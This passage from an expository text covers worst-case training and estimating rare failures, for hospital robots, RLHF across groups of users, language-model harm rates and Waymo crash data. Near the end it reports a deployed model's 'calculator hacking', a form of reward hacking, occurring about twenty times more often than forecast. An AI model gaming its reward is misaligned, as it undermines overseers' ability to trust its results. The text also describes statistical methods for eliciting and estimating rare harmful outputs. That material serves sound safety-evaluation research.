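| Varied bodies, all episodes | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Varied bodies, worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Varied bodies, worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Varied bodies, worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

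Most of the improvement in the mean came simply from varying the bodies during training. Concentrating on the worst tenth then doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by 5 per cent. However, training on the worst half did worse than training on everything, even on the hard bodies, so results do not improve steadily as training narrows to the worst cases.

The objective in *EPOpt* uses the expected return on each robot body, but the method runs only one episode per body, so a low return could come from either a hard body or bad luck. This matters little for the hopper, where only the starting position varies by chance between episodes on the same body. Applied to hospital sites, the same procedure would pick out an easy site that happened to have a collision that day.

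### Training on the hardest tasks

In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues (2023) optimise performance at the worst sites, as defined by the formula above. Their agents are not told which task they face and have to infer it from experience, as a robot might learn during its first shifts that a building's doors are heavy.

Tamar and colleagues had to make a correction when training on the worst episodes, because a policy affects how likely each episode is. Focusing on tasks also removes the need for that correction, since a policy cannot change how common each task is, such as how many hospitals have heavy doors. Greenberg and colleagues prove that engineers can therefore use standard algorithms.

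Training only on the worst tasks in each batch still failed on every version of a simulated running cheetah. Their better method, RoML, changes which tasks the agent practises:

1. Draw a batch of tasks and train on all of them.
2. Find the tasks with the lowest returns, typically the worst fifth.
3. Shift the sampling towards tasks like those, while still drawing some from the original distribution.
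4. Repeat, since the hard tasks may change as the agent improves.

RoML was added to two existing algorithms to improve their performance on the worst 5 per cent of tasks. It raised the average over those tasks in all 18 comparisons on simulated bodies, though sometimes by a negligible amount. With a cheetah whose body mass varied, the average over the worst tasks rose from 1,072 to 1,259, and the average over all tasks rose slightly, from 1,558 to 1,581. With a humanoid whose mass varied, the average over the worst tasks rose from 1,283 to 1,378, but the average over all tasks fell from 1,645 to 1,580.

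### Serving the worst-served group of users

For language models, the instances are usually groups of people. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ and looks for the policy that does best for the group with the lowest reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, and the last term penalises drifting away from the original model. At each update, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains on that group's reward model.

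Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's. These are the average win rates over three pairs of simulated groups, in per cent:

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.0 | 45.4 |

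The middle row is the fairer comparison, because the MaxMin reward models seem to have been trained on evenly mixed data. The gain over that row is smaller than the large gain over the last row, and with 50 test prompts a few points could be noise.

Another weakness of the objective is that reward models learn from people's choices, which reveal only differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every score from one group's reward model would not change its predictions, but it could change which group appears worst served. Developers need a common zero point, such as each group's reward for the original model's answers, and even then the groups' scales may differ.

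Separate reward models bring back the problem of small groups, because each model learns only from its own group's data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF approached parity between the groups only once the minority reached about 20 per cent. They trained a shared layer of the reward model on every group's data and gave each group its own weights on top. The table shows the minority's average score on two tasks.

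| Minority's share | Film reviews, separate | Film reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped whenever the minority was very small. On mathematics, it made results worse once the minority reached 15 per cent. The groups had less in common there because the majority mainly wanted short answers and the minority mainly wanted long explanations. Both methods fell far short of the scores the minority would have had with the true rewards, which were 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

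### Giving different groups different policies

All these methods search for one policy that suits everyone. Once the supplier knows about the fire doors, it could instead run Generalist at the fiftieth hospital and Specialist at the rest. The average would be 81.88, higher than with either policy alone, and no site would score below 76.

This is harder with users, who belong to several groups at once. Training a separate policy for every combination of $K$ groups could mean $2^K$ policies, most with hardly any data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead trains a single policy, GLHF, that takes a user's group memberships as input. It proves a guarantee for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. Adding groups to the list requires little extra data, but the number of users needed grows in inverse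 proportion to the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up 1 per cent of users, the same accuracy requires ten times as many users in total as if it made up 10 per cent.

A group's distortion is the average benefit it would get from the best single policy for that group, divided by the benefit it actually gets, so 1 means that nothing has been lost. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under a method that treated everyone alike. This means the group got roughly 93 per cent of the possible benefit under GLHF and roughly 78 per cent under the other method. Choosing among four coffees is far simpler than writing an answer, and GLHF works only if the system knows the user's groups.

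### Is worst-case training too cautious?

The evidence is mixed on how much robustness reduces average performance. The hopper lost 5 per cent of its mean return but gained a great deal on bodies that were hard to control. RoML lowered the overall average in 13 of its 18 comparisons, and in one of them the average fell by 13 per cent while the worst tasks improved by only 1 per cent. A robust policy isn't always cautious, though. The humanoid learned to cope with a heavy body by leaning forward, so that gravity pulled it along. For language models, *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) trains for the worst case over a set of plausible preferences and reports comparable performance when the preferences are as expected.

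Owners can also choose something between the average and the worst case. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) minimises a mixture of the two losses:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_{g} \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_{g} L_g,$$

where $L_g$ is the loss for group $g$, $\mu_g$ is the group's weight, and $\chi$ runs from 0 for the average to 1 for the worst group. If the supplier mixed average return and worst-site return in the same way, Generalist would win once the worst site counted for just over 4 per cent.

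*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) adjusts each group's weight during training, giving more weight to groups with a lower running average of past rewards. A group that has averaged 0.5 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one that has averaged 0.7, but no group's weight falls to zero. On survey questions, with three small models, this improved alignment with the worst-served group by up to 28 per cent over plain averaging. In most configurations, it also gave better overall alignment than training only on the worst-served group.

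### When no policy can serve an instance well

A more serious objection is that a single case where every policy does badly can determine the worst-case score. Suppose the doors at the fiftieth hospital jam, and no existing policy earns more than −18 there. The worst-case score is then −18 for both Specialist and Generalist, however well they do elsewhere. If a new policy earned −17 at that hospital and 42 at each of the other 49, worst-case training would select it over both.

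Greenberg and colleagues give this as a reason to average over a share of the worst tasks instead of using only the minimum. Over the worst five sites, Specialist averages 62, Generalist 57.2 and the new policy 30.2, so the hopeless site no longer determines the ranking. It is still one of the five, however, and with several such sites the problem would return.

Another solution is to compare each site with the best that any policy could do there, as distortion does for groups of users. A site where nothing works then shows almost no shortfall, so training no longer concentrates on it. However, the best possible result at each site is hard to know. Greenberg and colleagues also tested PAIRED, a method that trains on shortfalls of this kind. On the cheetah with varying mass, it averaged 438 over the worst tasks, compared with 1,259 for RoML.

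### Variation that nobody included

Each method covers only the cases that someone has specified in advance. A robust decision process needs a set of possible dynamics, GLHF needs a list of groups, and RoML needs a known distribution of tasks and some control over which ones the agent trains on.

The protection can extend a little beyond the list. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper with a fixed torso mass while varying the other three properties, then tested it with different masses. It coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when training had also varied the mass. They also showed how to correct a wrong list. When the real body was far from anything the engineers had expected, the algorithm used each new episode to revise its estimate of the body's mass and friction, and it found a good policy after 11 episodes, whereas training from scratch would have taken more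 than 20,000.

The algorithm could make that correction because it could already adjust mass and friction. But the hospital's engineers might vary the doors, floors and corridor widths in their simulator and never think to vary whether patients can hear a robot coming. A policy could then do well at every simulated site and still be dangerous on a ward for people with hearing loss.

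## How can a catastrophe be estimated when it has hardly ever happened?

The example gives Careful's rate of serious collisions as 1 shift in 100,000. A real hospital would have to estimate that rate from its own records, which would probably contain no collisions.

### What a clean record shows

If a policy has a collision in each shift with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ shifts in a row without one is $(1-p)^n$. The usual approach is to find the rate at which such a clean record would be only 5 per cent likely, and to treat any higher rate as ruled out:

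$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9 per cent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 per cent after 50.

The hospital would need about 300,000 collision-free shifts to show that Careful has a collision in fewer than 1 shift in 100,000. With 20 robots working three shifts a day, that would take almost 14 years. Careful would also probably fail the test, because a policy whose true rate is 1 in 100,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300,000 shifts without a collision. One collision raises the bound to $4.74/n$, and the hospital then needs about 474,000 shifts in total. A policy would have to be nearly 30 times safer than the target to have a 90 per cent chance of passing the original test.

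Ruling out a rate as high as Fast's is much easier. It takes 3,000 clean shifts, or 50 days, and Careful has a 97 per cent chance of completing them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a similar point about language models. If a model gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time, 299 prompts are enough to keep the risk of wrongly passing it below 5 per cent. AdvBench, a common safety benchmark, has 520 prompts, but testing for a harm ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts.

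Engineers need fewer tests if they already have good reason to trust a policy. Suppose they know that its collision rate is either Fast's or Careful's. If they think the two equally likely, about 3,200 shifts without a collision will reduce the probability that the rate is Fast's to 4 per cent. If simulations have already made them 90 per cent sure that it is Careful's, 1,000 shifts are enough. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) presents such a method for self-driving cars, designed to use prior knowledge without letting optimism distort the result.

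The formula also assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble future use. Thousands of shifts on one quiet ward are weak evidence about a busy one. A trial with few users has the same weakness. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 1,000, perhaps people with a particular illness. A trial with 100 users has a 90 per cent chance of including none of them, whether each person has one conversation or 500. For this kind of harm, $n$ is the number of users, so if none of the 100 is harmed, the formula gives a bound of 3 per cent.

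### Why old logs contain so little

Even years of logs from a hospital's robots may be of limited use, because Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that safety violations are likely to be very rare in them. Owners allow little exploration on a real system, so the logs may cover only a small part of what could happen.

Suppose a robot passes 50 corners in a shift, and taking a corner at full speed injures someone 1 time in 50,000. Fast takes every corner at full speed, so it averages 1 collision in 1,000 shifts. Careful takes 1 corner in 100 at full speed, so it averages 1 collision in 100,000 shifts. The hospital has logs of 20,000 Careful shifts and wants to know how dangerous Fast would be.

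The logs contain a million corners, but Careful took only about 10,000 of them at full speed. There is an 82 per cent chance that none of those led to a collision, in which case the reweighting method for old logs estimates Fast's collision rate as zero. If there was one collision, the method counts it 100 times, because Fast takes corners at full speed 100 times as often as Careful. The estimate is then 1 collision in 200 shifts, which is five times too high. The method is right on average, but its estimate from any single set of logs is badly wrong.

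### Searching for failures

If engineers can choose the conditions of a test, they can concentrate on the ones most likely to make the agent fail. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting point. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from its training, when it was weaker and failed more often. To search for a failure, their method draws many starting points at random, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

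They tested this on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The humanoid typically fell once in 110,000 episodes. The first two rows of the table are medians over five agents. The last two show how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence.

| Episodes needed | Car | Humanoid |
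|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

In the median case, the search found failures with 198 times fewer episodes for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate took 14 times fewer episodes for the car and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. The savings are smaller for estimation because it has to cover every way the system can fail, whereas a search can stop at the first failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes this distinction between finding one failure and estimating its probability.

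Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies saved at different stages of training. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so their results gave no basis for choosing among them. Using the guided estimates, the researchers picked a policy more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in similar ways to the final version. An early delivery robot might hit people because it brakes too late, while the finished robot hits them only when sunlight blinds its camera. A predictor trained on late braking would then direct the search to the wrong situations. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They also considered retesting the final agent in the situations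 that caused failures during training. This often works well, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those situations and still fell in others.

### Making rare events common

Guided tests produce far more failures than normal use would, so engineers have to correct for this before estimating the failure rate in normal use. They can use importance sampling, as with old logs, but here they choose how often each condition appears in the data.

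Suppose a patient steps out of a blind doorway in 1 shift in 100, and Fast hits the patient in a tenth of those shifts and never hits anyone otherwise. The engineers simulate 1,000 shifts and put such a patient in half of them. They should see about 50 collisions. They weight each collision by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 1 collision per 1,000 shifts. Ordinary simulation would need more than 50,000 shifts to be as precise.

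The estimate's accuracy depends on the figure for how often patients step out. If they actually do so in 3 shifts in 100, the collision rate is three times the estimate. The tests also have to include ordinary shifts. Engineers who simulated only patients in doorways would miss any collision with another cause, and they could not tell this from the estimate. Uesato and colleagues calculate that sampling is most efficient when each condition is drawn in proportion to its normal frequency times the square root of its failure probability, which makes dangerous conditions appear more often without displacing the rest.

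For a language model, the rare event may be an unusual answer to an ordinary-looking prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each and always chose the most likely next word. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them when it was randomly sampled 10,000 times per request.

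To avoid taking so many samples, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

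These estimates apply to one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to what happens in use. Errors by the program that judges the answers can also distort the estimate. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers and the true rate of harmful ones is 1 in 10,000, false alarms will outnumber real cases by about ten to one.

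### Extending the tail

Causing many failures on purpose may be dangerous, even in a test. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, instead uses near misses to estimate how often something worse will happen.

Suppose the hospital records the closest that each robot comes to a person during a shift. It finds a distance below 40 centimetres in 1 shift in 10, below 30 in 1 in 100, and below 20 in 1 in 1,000. Each reduction of 10 centimetres makes the event ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, a robot will touch someone in about 1 shift in 100,000. The hospital can make this estimate from a few thousand shifts without contact.

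Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this idea to language models. They start with the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful output, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt can look safe in a test and still have a small chance of producing harm, so it can serve as a near miss. They convert each probability $p$ to a score,

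$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it on the other. Extending the line predicts the worst prompt in a much larger set.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

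Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, which included evaluation sets as small as 100 prompts, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. This method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

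Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, whereas real models receive billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues also drew both sets of prompts from the same source, so the experiments don't cover users who change their behaviour or attackers who adapt.

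Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a serious weakness in the method when they tested it on real users' prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that the method works only if the line stays straight beyond the data and the evaluation includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. The hospital's estimate could go wrong in the same way. A robot whose camera occasionally fails may hit someone without ever having come close to anyone before, and the record of distances would not show the risk.

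Their remedy is to change the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly predict the worst cases in a large set from a small one and adjust the model to reduce the error, using only adjustments that would also lower the risk. In a small grid world with rare traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, though ordinary training to raise the agent's return did about as well. In a test where a language model had to keep a password secret, the new method reduced the error about 60-fold, while training that simply minimised risk reduced it less than sixfold.

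### What 271 million miles can settle

With enough exposure, an operator can count the harm directly. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about three, or 95 per cent fewer. Chance can't explain a gap that large, since observing three crashes puts the upper bound on the expected number at about eight. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 per cent less frequent. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that a federal regulator requires and published the data for others to check.

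Deaths are still too rare to compare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, estimated that demonstrating a self-driving car's reliability could take millions or even billions of miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo has driven slightly less than that, so even a record with no deaths would not be enough. Showing a death rate 95 per cent lower, which would match Waymo's reduction in serious injuries, would take about 5.5 billion miles without a death. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

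The evidence is also unsettled for some kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, compared with 13 expected for human drivers, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Results can also vary between cities. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, which found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin.

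### When the policy or its use changes

Waymo's total combines many software releases, which is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect but doesn't show that the latest release is safe. Waymo therefore assesses each release separately before deploying it. Under the strict view in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results are evidence of reliability only for the version that was tested.

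By that standard, every retraining resets the count of clean shifts to zero. If the hospital's 20 robots received a new policy every month, each version would run for about 1,800 shifts. A month without collisions would leave an upper bound of 1 collision in 600 shifts, so the hospital could never rule out a rate as high as Fast's. Cursor, which can release a new model every few hours, has even less time to observe each version.

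Some of the evidence still applies if only the robots' use changes. For example, if the robots move to a ward where patients step out of doorways three times as often, the engineers can reweight the results of their earlier simulation to get the new collision rate without running it again. After retraining, they have to repeat the simulation, because the new policy may react differently to the same patient. The old policy's failures can still suggest where to look first.

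Engineers can also use logs to answer some questions about a small change. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works only if everything else stays the same and the agent doesn't act differently because it knows about the change. If the hospital adds a rule that ends a delivery whenever someone comes within a metre, the engineers can replay old shifts and see which collisions it would have prevented. If the rule instead makes the robot look for another route, the logs don't show what the robot would do next. In the paper's experiment with a coding agent, 7,200 logged episodes weren't able to settle whether to adopt either of two rules of this second kind. Rerunning only the interrupted episodes from saved states led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent.

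OpenAI tests new language models in a similar way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast how often each would occur after launch. Across several releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. But for GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not fully reproduce the conditions of real use, such as the tools available to the model. Changes in what users asked mattered less.

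The study set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent, or 1 conversation in 33,000. A harm as rare as Careful's collisions would fall below that threshold.
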